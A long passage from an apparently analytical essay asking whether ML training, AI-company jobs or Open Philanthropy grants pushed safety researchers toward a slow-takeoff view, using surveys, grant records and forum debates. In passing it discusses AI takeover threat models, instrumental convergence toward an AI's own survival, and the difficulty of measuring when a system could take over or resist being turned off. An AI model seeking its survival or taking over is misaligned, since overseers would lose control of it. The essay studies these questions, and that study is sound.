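
Everyday work in machine learning could have led researchers to expect gradual progress, even if they had never heard of scaling laws. People who build machine-learning systems spend much of their time making small changes, retraining the model and checking whether its score went up. Most gains are small, and larger ones tend to come from larger training runs. The hypothesis is that these researchers expect advanced AI to improve in the same way. People trained in philosophy, mathematics or decision theory (the study of how an ideal agent would choose) are more likely to start from what a perfectly capable agent could do, and so find it easier to imagine a sudden leap.

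If the hypothesis is right, people with machine-learning training should expect a slower takeoff than others who have seen the same arguments. The training would also have to cause the difference, rather than their interest in advanced AI or where they work.

### Two styles of forecasting

In a series of essays in 2022, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, contrasted the two styles, which he called Engineering and Philosophy. He wrote in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* that most machine-learning researchers predict the future by extrapolating trends. He told a reader that the field's default was about 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, and that his own mix was 70% empiricism and 30% philosophy.

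But Steinhardt did not think the trends pointed to smooth progress. He listed four occasions when a gradual increase in some quantity had produced something new. Cheap storage made machine learning practical by about 1995, and cheap computing did the same for deep neural networks by about 2015. In 2020 GPT-3 proved able to learn a task from a few examples. In 2021 researchers described networks that had memorised their training problems after 1,000 steps but failed on new ones until about step 100,000, when they suddenly began to solve them. The gaps between these events were getting shorter, so extrapolating this trend implied that other trends would break more often. Steinhardt admitted that his list probably favoured recent and striking cases.

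Jacob Steinhardt wanted forecasters to use thought experiments about ideal agents as well as evidence from current systems. *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor* criticises early thought experiments for imagining one AI far more powerful than any other technology, when there would probably be many systems with a continuous range of abilities. He also thought that people who rely on such experiments pay too little attention to how smoothly neural networks train. Yet one of his own thought experiments suggested that AI behaviour could change abruptly if future systems learn mostly while in use, which is much faster than the small adjustments through which today's models mostly learn during training. *Anchor Weights for ML* gives current machine learning about 37% of the total weight, complex systems such as brains and economies 28%, and thought experiments 19%.

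Steinhardt therefore agreed with Christiano that many systems would compete, and with Yudkowsky that new abilities could appear without much warning. His training had given him a habit of looking at trends, but it did not determine what he concluded from them.

In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), Richard Ngo suggested another way that training could matter, arguing that machine-learning and alignment researchers had long worked with different concepts. In machine learning, designers specified an AI's goal by writing a reward function, so the idea of telling an AI what to do in plain language made little sense. Machine learning also had no obvious place for situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it. Ngo thought that even researchers who accepted such an idea in principle often failed to work out what it implied for their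 other views, partly because the implications threatened their identities and career plans.

Ngo did not discuss takeoff speed, and he thinks the alignment researchers' concepts proved better. Still, his account would explain how someone could dismiss the case for a fast takeoff without weighing it, since that case involves an AI that understands its own design and sets out to improve it. Steinhardt doubted that abstractions such as "goals" would map neatly onto real systems. If he was right, people trained to reason about ideal agents could make the opposite mistake and be confident about the wrong thing.

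### What the surveys found

In 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups with different backgrounds how likely superintelligence was to follow human-level AI within two years and within thirty. The table shows the median probabilities they gave.

| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 10% | 60% |
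| Attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 5% | 55% |
| Authors from a list of the 100 most cited in AI | 29 | 5% | 50% |

The two mainstream technical groups gave a quick takeoff half the probability that the theorists did, as the hypothesis predicts. But attendees of the general-intelligence conferences gave the highest probabilities, and the vast majority of them also did technical work. Interest in building general AI seems to separate the groups better than technical training does. The mainstream groups' answers are also weak evidence, because only 10% of the Greek association's members and 29% of the most-cited authors replied.

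AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers about an intelligence explosion in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The first two surveys went to people who had published at either of two leading conferences, and the third covered six leading conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people answered the 2023 survey, 15% of those who received it. Each person saw only some of the questions.

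Respondents had to assume that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the wording of the three questions. One asked how likely it was that machine intelligence would then dramatically speed up global technological improvement, for example by a factor of ten. Another asked how likely machines were to become vastly better than humans at all professions. The third presented an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, and asked how likely that argument was to be broadly correct. The medians are below, with the number of replies in brackets.

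| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic speed-up within 2 years | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Dramatic speed-up within 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |
| The feedback argument is broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |

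Opinions varied widely around these medians. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the middle half of the 2016 answers ranged from 5% to 50% for a dramatic speed-up within two years, and from 1% to 25% for vastly better AI. Scott Alexander reported on his blog Slate Star Codex that 29% of respondents that year rated the feedback argument likely or quite likely to be correct.

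The typical machine-learning researcher therefore thought superintelligence within two years unlikely, but gave the basic argument for an intelligence explosion about an even chance of being right. Accepting that argument doesn't require expecting a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense. If economic growth rose tenfold along with technological progress, from 2.8% a year to 28%, world output would double in about 2.8 years, which is faster than his four-year doubling but slower than his one-year doubling. The questions also start from a very late point, when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. A gradualist would expect the world to have changed enormously by then.

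The strongest evidence on this question is that survey respondents gave an intelligence explosion almost the same probabilities in 2023 as in 2016. Larger training runs became central to the field between those surveys, and the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for only five years, so about half had started after the 2016 survey. If experience of scaling made people expect a slower takeoff, the later respondents should have given lower probabilities. Forecasts of timelines did change. In a single year, the date by which the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

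Perhaps the answers stayed the same because few respondents had thought much about the question. Small changes in wording had large effects in these surveys. In 2023, people asked for the year by which such machines were 50% likely gave answers that implied a wait of 17 years, while people asked for probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied 34. In 2016, the median answer was 40 years for machines that could do every task but 50 years for machines that could do an AI researcher's job, even though that job is one of the tasks. Automated AI research would drive an intelligence explosion, so respondents who were vague about when AI research would be automated may not have had firm views on what would follow.

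The hypothesis may also be wrong about what working in machine learning is like. Most of the 2023 respondents said their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time working in it than in the first. Someone who extrapolated from that experience would expect progress to keep accelerating.

### Gradual, or just a long way off?

Someone may give fast takeoff a low probability because they expect AI to improve gradually, or because they doubt it will ever advance far enough for a takeoff. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, 74 researchers described what they thought people who worry about AI risk misunderstood. Only five mentioned the expectation of sudden or surprising events, while 13 said these people underestimated how far away human-level AI was at the current rate of progress.

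A similar list of objections came from Vael Gates's 2022 interviews with about 100 AI researchers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) used a language model to extract the main objections to AI risk from 42 of the transcripts, then turned them into nine statements for a new survey. None of the statements was about the speed of takeoff. They included the claims that human-level AI was too far away to worry about, that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, and that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI.

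Field sent the survey to 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Only 27% agreed that existing methods could produce AI better at science than the best human scientists, and 42% thought such AI was too far away to be worth worrying about. At most, 63% had heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Many machine-learning researchers, then, had barely come across the older case for danger, let alone considered and rejected it.

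The safety researchers in the sample were the most likely to think that existing methods would be enough to reach advanced AI. On a five-point scale of agreement, they averaged 3.57, against 2.40 for academics. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship, so the exact gap means little. But it suggests that machine-learning researchers outside the safety field doubted that existing methods were enough, which the gradual view usually assumes. Someone who thinks a major idea is still missing has more reason to expect a jump when it is found.

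Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, even found that belief in a smooth path and belief in an explosion went together. They interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Those at leading AI companies mostly thought incremental improvements would lead to AI that could automate AI research, and they took an intelligence explosion seriously. Academics more often thought new ideas were needed, and were more sceptical of explosive growth. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one company researcher expected change to be gradual and visible. The sample was not random, since 182 people were invited and some of the participants came through personal contacts.

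All but a few of the participants were AI researchers, so technical training alone does not explain why they disagreed. Academic training may make people doubt large claims of any kind. The professor who saw no obstacle to automating a student's work also called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia", and academics said that decades of unfulfilled promises about AI had shaped the field. That kind of doubt applies to a slow takeoff too, because it would also require unprecedented growth.

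### People who don't fit

Some technically trained people have expected very rapid change since the early days of computing. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* quotes I. J. Good, a mathematician and early computer scientist, who wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. Good's mathematical background makes him hard for either side to use as evidence. David Krueger is a clearer example, as an academic machine-learning researcher who found a takeoff of under a month highly plausible.

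The best-known gradualists did not learn their view by training neural networks. Hanson argued mainly from economics, although he had done AI research before becoming an economist. Christiano had trained in mathematics and theoretical computer science before he worked on machine learning at OpenAI, and his essay drew its evidence from investment and evolution rather than experimental results. Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, did not come from machine learning either, but he adopted the engineering style of forecasting. His 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute modelled advanced AI on the way companies already develop it, as a growing collection of services, and criticised the habit of picturing AI as a single rational agent with a human-like mind.

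The gradual view can't have begun as a habit of machine-learning researchers, because the people who developed and spread it came from outside the field. Training in machine learning could at most have made later readers, including the many who moved from machine learning into safety, quicker to accept it. A few exceptions don't rule out that tendency. If 80% of machine-learning researchers and 50% of everyone else expected a slow takeoff, many people in both groups would still be exceptions.

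### Relevant experience or bias?

Even if training did have this effect, the experience might have been a good reason to change one's mind. People who have tried hundreds of modifications know how rarely one of them transforms a system. In 2016 AI Impacts asked between 59 and 71 researchers, depending on the question, how much less progress the field would have made over the past decade with roughly half as much of each input. The median answers were 50% less for improvements in algorithms or the falling cost of computing, 40% less for data or funding, and 30% less for researchers' effort. No input stood out as the one that mattered, which counts somewhat against the idea that AI progress depends on a single missing insight. This would have been hard to learn through philosophical reasoning alone.

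If this experience is informative, it should help people forecast progress, but if it biases them towards expecting small steps, they should keep underestimating how much AI will improve. Their record so far looks more like bias. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a September 2025 paper which reported that domain experts underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

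The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI scientists, economists and other experts made a similar mistake with a set of hard programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that 33% meant solving five of the fifteen problems, so the jump was less dramatic than the percentages suggest.

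Training in machine learning probably didn't cause these errors. The institute also asked superforecasters, whom it selects for their record of accurate predictions rather than their knowledge of AI. Their forecasts were usually similar to the experts', and when the two groups differed, the superforecasters tended to expect less progress. Underestimating AI therefore appears to be common among careful forecasters whatever their background. These errors are also mostly about timelines rather than takeoff.

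A better test would ask people with and without training in machine learning to forecast both next year's results and the effects of automating AI research. If the trained people forecast next year's results better, their experience would deserve some weight on that question. It would bias them if it led them to assume, without a reason, that progress would continue at the same pace after AI took over the research. Before 2022, years of training models could give a researcher good grounds to doubt that human-level AI would appear overnight, but very little basis for judging what would happen once it existed, because no one had any experience of AI systems doing most of the work of improving AI.

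## Did working inside AI companies favour the gradual view?

Many safety researchers worked for companies that hoped to sell AI, and such companies have an interest in the gradual view. If dangerous abilities appear first in weak systems, releasing those systems helps people learn about the danger. But if AI is likely to leap past human ability within a week, people learn little from each release, and it may bring the leap closer. Employees may therefore have drifted towards a view that justified their work. Or perhaps the people who wanted these jobs already held the view.

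### The move into companies

Nobody seems to have counted how many safety researchers moved into AI companies, but several of the most influential did. Christiano went to OpenAI after finishing a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, and eventually ran its language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). Ngo's August 2026 history of the field, *What just happened?*, covers many of the other moves.

| Researcher | Company work | Afterwards |
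|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, 2017–2021 | Alignment Research Center |
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI | Co-founded Anthropic in 2021 |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI, then DeepMind | UK AI Security Institute |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind, then OpenAI from 2021 | Anthropic |
| Richard Ngo | DeepMind from 2018, OpenAI from 2021 | Independent research |

Inside the companies, safety research soon helped make better products. Christiano, Irving, Leike and Amodei all worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind those people prefer. OpenAI found that its raters preferred a small model trained this way to a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, although the small model may have learned the tastes of those particular raters. ChatGPT grew out of this work and out of WebGPT, a model that could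 browse the internet. Ngo recalls that several researchers who cared about alignment joined the WebGPT project partly because a model that could look things up might be more honest.

People who expect gradual progress can count work inside AI companies as practice for aligning stronger systems, while those who expect a sudden leap are more likely to think it speeds up AI.

### What companies gain from the gradual view

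In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued for releasing AI step by step. It said a gradual transition would give people and governments time to understand AI, adapt the economy and introduce regulation. Developers would also learn from weaker systems, and so face fewer problems that they had only one chance to solve. OpenAI added that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, which gave it a reason to stay at the frontier.

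OpenAI's support for a slow takeoff was more a preference than a forecast. It wrote that "a slower takeoff is easier to make safe", but it expected the transition to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages" even if it began slowly. A company can use the gradual view to justify its products without being confident that takeoff will be gradual.

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), Scott Alexander compared the statement to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that a company will keep its promises, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's reasoning is wrong. A slow takeoff would give people more time to respond, whatever OpenAI's motives for pointing this out.

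Anthropic's 2023 statement of its core views relied less on a slow takeoff. In it, Anthropic warned that "rapid AI progress will be disruptive to society" and might set off competitive races. The company justified building frontier models by arguing that some serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human level, so researchers would need such systems to study them. This argument assumes some continuity, since a model has to show a problem before it can do irreparable harm, but it doesn't require years of extraordinary economic growth first.

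Expecting a fast takeoff can also be a reason to build AI. If whoever builds the first superintelligence controls what happens next, a careful group might try to get there before a careless one. As Ngo understands it, MIRI once hoped to build advanced AI itself, on its own theoretical foundations. So either view could justify starting an AI company, but the gradual view was much better suited to a company that released products along the way.

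Some company researchers' plans still depend on AI improving gradually. Sam Marks leads Anthropic's team for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check. In August 2026 he defended "iterative safe development of successive AI systems" in a comment under *What just happened?*. The plan requires each generation to be useful enough to help make the next one safe, without taking over. Ngo objected that nobody has a reliable measure of how close a system is to being able to take over, so the plan could seem to be working until it failed.

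### The overhang argument

Companies could also argue that building AI sooner would make takeoff slower. The argument has four steps:

1. AI's abilities depend on several inputs, including chips, money and research.
2. If people neglect one input while the others grow, AI falls further behind what it could be.
3. When someone finally exploits the neglected input, AI improves abruptly.
4. Exploiting it earlier brings advanced AI closer but leaves less room for a sudden jump.

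A developer that spends $10 million on each training run can increase this a thousandfold before it reaches $10 billion, while one that already spends $5 billion can only double it. After that, progress has to wait for better chips, new ideas or still more money.

OpenAI used a version of this argument in its 2023 statement, quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. The company wrote that many of its staff thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". If advanced AI came soon, it would have less unused computing power to exploit. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an outside attempt to explain OpenAI's reasoning, added that people would probably need each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, which is easier if the two are similar.

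Christiano applied the argument to his own work. In passages that Ngo quotes, he wrote that avoiding RLHF would make people underestimate AI for longer, "leading to faster and more abrupt change later". He also thought that neglecting agents built from language models would create "dry tinder", because investment would rush in once they became profitable.

Christiano did not think that speeding up AI was free. Suppose that bringing progress forward by one day now slows it by *c* days later, and that a day later is worth *v* times as much as a day now. The net benefit, measured in present days, is

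*cv* − 1.

Christiano guessed that *c* was about 0.5 for language-model agents. He thought later days might be worth twice as much, because researchers could study systems that were actually dangerous and governments would be paying more attention. The benefit is then 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the acceleration does neither good nor harm. But he considered values of *c* from 0 to 0.9 reasonable, which would give a range from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. By 2023 he thought faster AI progress in general had probably been harmful since around the time of GPT-3.

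The AI safety company Conjecture criticised Christiano's reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It argued that a small acceleration now could bring catastrophe much closer, and that small accelerations by many researchers would add up to a large one. It also saw no clear line between using up an overhang and discovering new abilities, because researchers who try to extract everything an existing model can do may find methods that improve every later model too.

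Ngo objected that people used the argument to defend speeding up almost every input to AI. They chose the input they wanted to work on and assumed that something else would limit progress later. He called this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the supposed limit was always whatever safety researchers had not yet decided to accelerate. Some of them had worked to make it easier for AI researchers to get American visas, and others were considering a Europe-wide AI project.

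Christiano's own accounting supports this objection. He noted that speeding up everything by one day makes everything happen a day earlier, so *c* must average zero across all inputs. If speeding up one input gives back time later, speeding up another must take time away. He thought that speeding up software research probably gives time back and that speeding up the supply of chips probably takes it away. His argument therefore can't justify accelerating every input.

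Altman seems to have tried to do both. Ngo remembers him arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would relieve a compute overhang. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. By that time, investment in AI was also transforming the supply of hardware. Ngo cites an estimate that this investment accounted for 39% of US real GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025.

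Some of the people Ngo criticised also found fault with the argument. Marks thought most of Christiano's reasons for working on RLHF looked solid in retrospect, but called the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked". A commenter who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team rejected the honesty argument for WebGPT at the time, and remembered saying "i told you so" when OpenAI turned out to be investing heavily in faster chips.

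Another commenter replied that Ngo had confused the date of takeoff with its speed. Everyone agreed that working on AI now would bring takeoff forward, but an earlier takeoff would have fewer chips to run on. If the world's computing power doubles every two years, a takeoff that starts four years early has only a quarter as much. This should slow takeoff even if AI improves itself through software alone, a possibility that Ngo thought made the overhang argument incoherent.

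The reply corrects part of Ngo's criticism, but it works only if early success doesn't attract enough investment to make up the difference. Someone else in the discussion thought that an explosion in AI abilities would now probably coincide with the steepest growth in hardware spending, close to the worst possible timing. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* also suggests that the effect depends on timelines. In that model, investing more before takeoff makes it significantly faster if it begins before investment has reached its maximum, but investing earlier doesn't change takeoff's top speed if investment is already at its maximum.

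The overhang argument is therefore reasonable for a particular input when other inputs are scarce, but it is a weak general defence of building AI quickly. It also isn't evidence that takeoff will be slow. Yudkowsky used overhang in 2008 as a reason to expect a jump, and people at OpenAI who wanted to use up the overhang accepted that a jump was possible.

### Did the jobs change people's minds?

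The gradual view began outside AI companies. Hanson argued for it from a university, and AI Impacts was an independent research group. In 2014, three years before he joined OpenAI, Christiano was questioning whether a single project could outgrow the rest of the world. He had been at OpenAI for about a year when he published "Takeoff Speeds", so the job may have affected how he made the case, but it can't have caused his original doubts.

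Rohin Shah also held the view before he joined DeepMind's safety team. *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* (Shah, 2020) summarised AI Impacts' interviews with four researchers, including Christiano and Shah himself, who was then a doctoral student at Berkeley. All four thought sudden jumps relatively unlikely. AI Impacts had chosen people who were optimistic about AI safety, so the interviews don't show how common the view was, but they do show that researchers could reach it without working for an AI company.

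A researcher could also hold the gradual view and oppose an employer's strategy. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed OpenAI's plan to build larger language models for the sake of safety research, and Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. But Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his time there. He thinks this let people treat Christiano's successful predictions as evidence in favour of the company's plans.

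Leaving a company did not usually lead people to abandon their view of takeoff either. Christiano left OpenAI months before he debated Yudkowsky on the subject in September 2021, and he still defended his essay. Ngo has become a severe critic of the companies since he left OpenAI, and regrets having been reluctant to criticise them. Yet he writes that Christiano "has been vindicated" in expecting a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky first predicted. This concession carries some weight because it helps the reputation of someone whose choices Ngo condemns. Christiano's own test is still unresolved, since world output has not yet doubled within a four-year period.

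Daniel Kokotajlo's case points the same way, since working at OpenAI evidently didn't turn him into a gradualist. Before he joined, he argued that humanity could lose control of its future before economic growth sped up. After he left and began warning the public about the company, a commenter under *What just happened?* described him as "pretty confident" that AI would explosively improve itself through better software alone. But these are only a few well-known people, and researchers with less settled opinions may have been easier to influence.

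Comparing company researchers with everyone else would not be enough to measure how working at a company affects their views, because the gradual view makes a company job more attractive. Suppose 50 of 100 researchers expect a slow takeoff, and 60% of them join companies, compared with 20% of the others. The companies then employ 30 researchers who expect a slow takeoff and 10 who don't, so 75% of their safety researchers hold the gradual view, while only 33% of those outside do. This gap arises without anyone changing their mind.

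The available comparisons don't show that company researchers favoured the gradual view more than others did. Members of DeepMind's alignment team disagreed in 2022 about whether AI would improve smoothly, and company researchers interviewed in 2025 took an intelligence explosion more seriously than academics did. Companies also had different ideas about how AI would advance. Ngo recalls that DeepMind's senior scientists expected progress to come from particular algorithms and insights, and paid relatively little attention to OpenAI's early language models.

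Companies had a clearer influence on what their employees said in public. Someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalled that the company advised researchers to answer questions about existential risk by dismissing it as science-fiction alarmism and saying its AI would be "safe by design". Relaxing this guidance took months of internal argument. The guidance was about risk, not takeoff speed, but it would have discouraged anyone at DeepMind from describing a sudden AI takeover. Colleagues and newcomers may therefore have heard less support for fast takeoff than there was.

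Working at the companies also gave researchers an audience. Jan Kulveit, replying to Ngo, said that in early 2023 his research group in Prague had discussed several ways to make language models more capable and kept quiet about them. The group got almost no credit for this, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Kulveit argued that people listened to Ngo and Kokotajlo partly because both had worked at OpenAI. Christiano probably benefited in the same way, so his job may have helped the gradual view spread even if it didn't change his mind. But the attention also helped Kokotajlo, who was warning of a much more abrupt takeoff.

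## Did funders steer the field towards it?

Open Philanthropy paid for much of the AI safety research outside the companies and also funded OpenAI. It could have spread the gradual view by funding people who already held it, by giving grantees a reason to adopt it, or by paying for reports that shaped the wider debate. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) made a related accusation, that mistaken beliefs about AI had determined how the funder spent its money. But he was writing about timelines and the risk of disaster, and takeoff speed played little part in the argument.

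### The early grants

Open Philanthropy was making grants on AI by 2015 and made the subject a major priority in 2016. The field was so small that a few million dollars could change it. In 2015 Open Philanthropy estimated that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had an annual budget of about $1 million.

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 | To pay for more of the good proposals in a research competition |
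| 2016 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | A successful conference on AI safety, and the hope of more such work |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years | To establish AI safety as an academic field |
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 over one year | Uncertainty about the value of its research, its unusual approach and its past contributions |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | $32,000 | To study strategic questions about AI risk |
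| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years | To gain a role in a leading developer's work on safety and governance |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years | A very positive review of one of its results |

Open Philanthropy made several of these grants to build a field rather than to back a particular theory. It hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would establish AI safety within mainstream AI research (*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*). It supported the Future of Life Institute largely because prominent people had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the institute's 2015 conference (*Future of Life Institute — General Support*).

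The OpenAI grant was $10 million a year, 20 times MIRI's first grant. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. It argued that AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that in that case OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important. "Transformative AI" was Karnofsky's term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

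Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI employees, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers when it decided that OpenAI and DeepMind were the most suitable organisations to work with, so people at OpenAI may have helped persuade the funder that OpenAI mattered. Open Philanthropy generally stopped including such disclosures in grant announcements that August, which makes similar ties behind later grants harder to trace.

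These ties make it hard to tell who influenced whom. Christiano was advising Open Philanthropy by 2016, well before he published "Takeoff Speeds", so the funder may have learned the gradual view from him. The ties also don't show that anyone received money for holding a particular view of takeoff.

None of the published reasons for these grants was about takeoff speed. The closest was the argument for OpenAI's importance, which was about how soon transformative AI might arrive rather than how quickly it would then improve. But the announcements were only summaries, and Open Philanthropy left out the details of its assessment of MIRI's research. Its staff could have discussed takeoff privately.

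### Was the MIRI grant a signal?

If Open Philanthropy had wanted to weaken the fast-takeoff view, MIRI was the obvious organisation to leave unfunded, but it gave MIRI a grant in 2016. Before making the grant, Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers (Christiano, Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Chris Olah) and eight outside academics to review some of MIRI's best recent work. All the work they reviewed came from MIRI's "agent foundations" programme, which was theoretical research on how a highly reliable AI should reason.

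The reviewers generally found the work difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that, without much more discussion, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. The advisers thought the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Of the four, Christiano tended to be the most optimistic about the research, although he became the best-known critic of MIRI's view of takeoff.

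A commenter on Yudkowsky's post said that Open Philanthropy could have given MIRI anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million and had picked the lower figure "for signaling reasons". This is largely correct, though Open Philanthropy thought there was a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose the figure that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI", wanting to show that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it enough to meet all its funding needs. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, it confirmed that it had worried that a large grant would look like too strong an endorsement.

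Even so, the grant covered about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget, and MIRI (2016) announced it as the largest it had ever received. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI's disagreement with the rest of the field as a reason to fund it. MIRI thought catastrophic accidents unusually likely, and Open Philanthropy wanted some researchers to concentrate on how standard approaches could go wrong. A funder trying to enforce a consensus would be unlikely to give that reason, although a funder can praise intellectual diversity without paying for all of it.

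Open Philanthropy had said it might renew the grant if MIRI's new programme, which was closer to machine learning, produced impressive results. But it increased its support in 2017 mainly because of MIRI's older, theoretical work. A leading machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of "logical induction", MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. It added $2,652,500 over two years in February 2019, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. The three grants totalled $6.9 million, so MIRI, the main home of the fast-takeoff view, was better funded while the gradual view was spreading than before.

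### What the funder thought about takeoff

Open Philanthropy did not take a side on takeoff in its early writing on AI. In a 2015 report, it warned that progress could be "surprisingly rapid" and leave society unprepared, but said it was highly uncertain how quickly AI would go from subhuman to superhuman intelligence. It noted that chess programs had taken decades to get from competing with the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. It also thought that narrower AI might change the world significantly before anyone built fully general AI, which is close to Christiano's picture. The report also included a version of the argument from human evolution, which supports a fast takeoff.

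In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that many people he had spoken to seemed to assume AI would advance through very many specialised insights. He thought the evidence fitted equally well with a few broad breakthroughs that brought rapid progress on many tasks at once, and that one to three more advances as general as deep learning might be enough for transformative AI. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he added that a few such breakthroughs could make progress rapid and unexpected, leaving society less able to prepare for any of the risks.

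When Open Philanthropy began to spend heavily on AI, its director was, if anything, more open to sudden progress than many of the people he consulted. Its later researchers may have moved towards Christiano's view, but the organisation did not begin by looking for people who shared it.

### The challenge of December 2025

Yudkowsky based his accusation mainly on two reports by Open Philanthropy staff. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra compared the computing power needed to train transformative AI with the computation done by brains and by evolution, and from this gave a median estimate that it would arrive in about 30 years. Joe Carlsmith later put the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI at roughly 5%. Yudkowsky considered both numbers badly wrong. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that the reports represented the organization's outlook, and that MIRI should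 address their premises if it wanted funding.

He asked for evidence that people who expected AI sooner, or thought disaster more likely, controlled substantial amounts of money before ChatGPT came out. He would not count the freedom to disagree as evidence, since an organisation can tolerate dissent without acting on it.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that funders need not base their grants on the outcome they think most likely. Many Open Philanthropy staff thought they could do more good in scenarios where AI arrived soon and the danger was high, so they deliberately funded work for those scenarios. Suppose a funder thinks early AI is 20% likely, and expects a grant that prepares for it to do five times as much good, if it happens, as a grant for late AI would do if AI came late. The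 expected benefit is 0.2 × 5 = 1 from preparing for early AI and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from preparing for late AI, so the funder should prepare for early AI even though it is less likely.

Shlegeris's best evidence was a 2016 essay in which Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and said he would not have made AI such a high priority otherwise. This shows that the possibility that AI would arrive soon affected the organisation's choices long before ChatGPT. Shlegeris believed that high estimates of risk had also affected them, but acknowledged that he had not given evidence for this.

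Rohin Shah was an Open Philanthropy grantee while he was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He agreed that its overall view in 2020 was roughly what Yudkowsky described, with a median timeline of about 30 years and about a 10% chance of ruin, but he doubted that these numbers had much effect on its technical grants. An Open Philanthropy employee once declined to tell him their view on a question because they didn't want grantees to copy it. Shah found this frustrating and argued that his group was too opinionated to copy a funder's views. He acknowledged that some communities deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, but guessed that this was due more to its staff's reputation as good thinkers than to its money.

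Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and wrote that from outside it looked like the standard pattern of "grantees telling the grantmaker what it wants to hear". He blamed a mixture of selection and researchers knowing who paid them, but didn't estimate how much each contributed. He also thought that papers tend to do more harm than good when their funder considers disaster unlikely but pays for them just in case.

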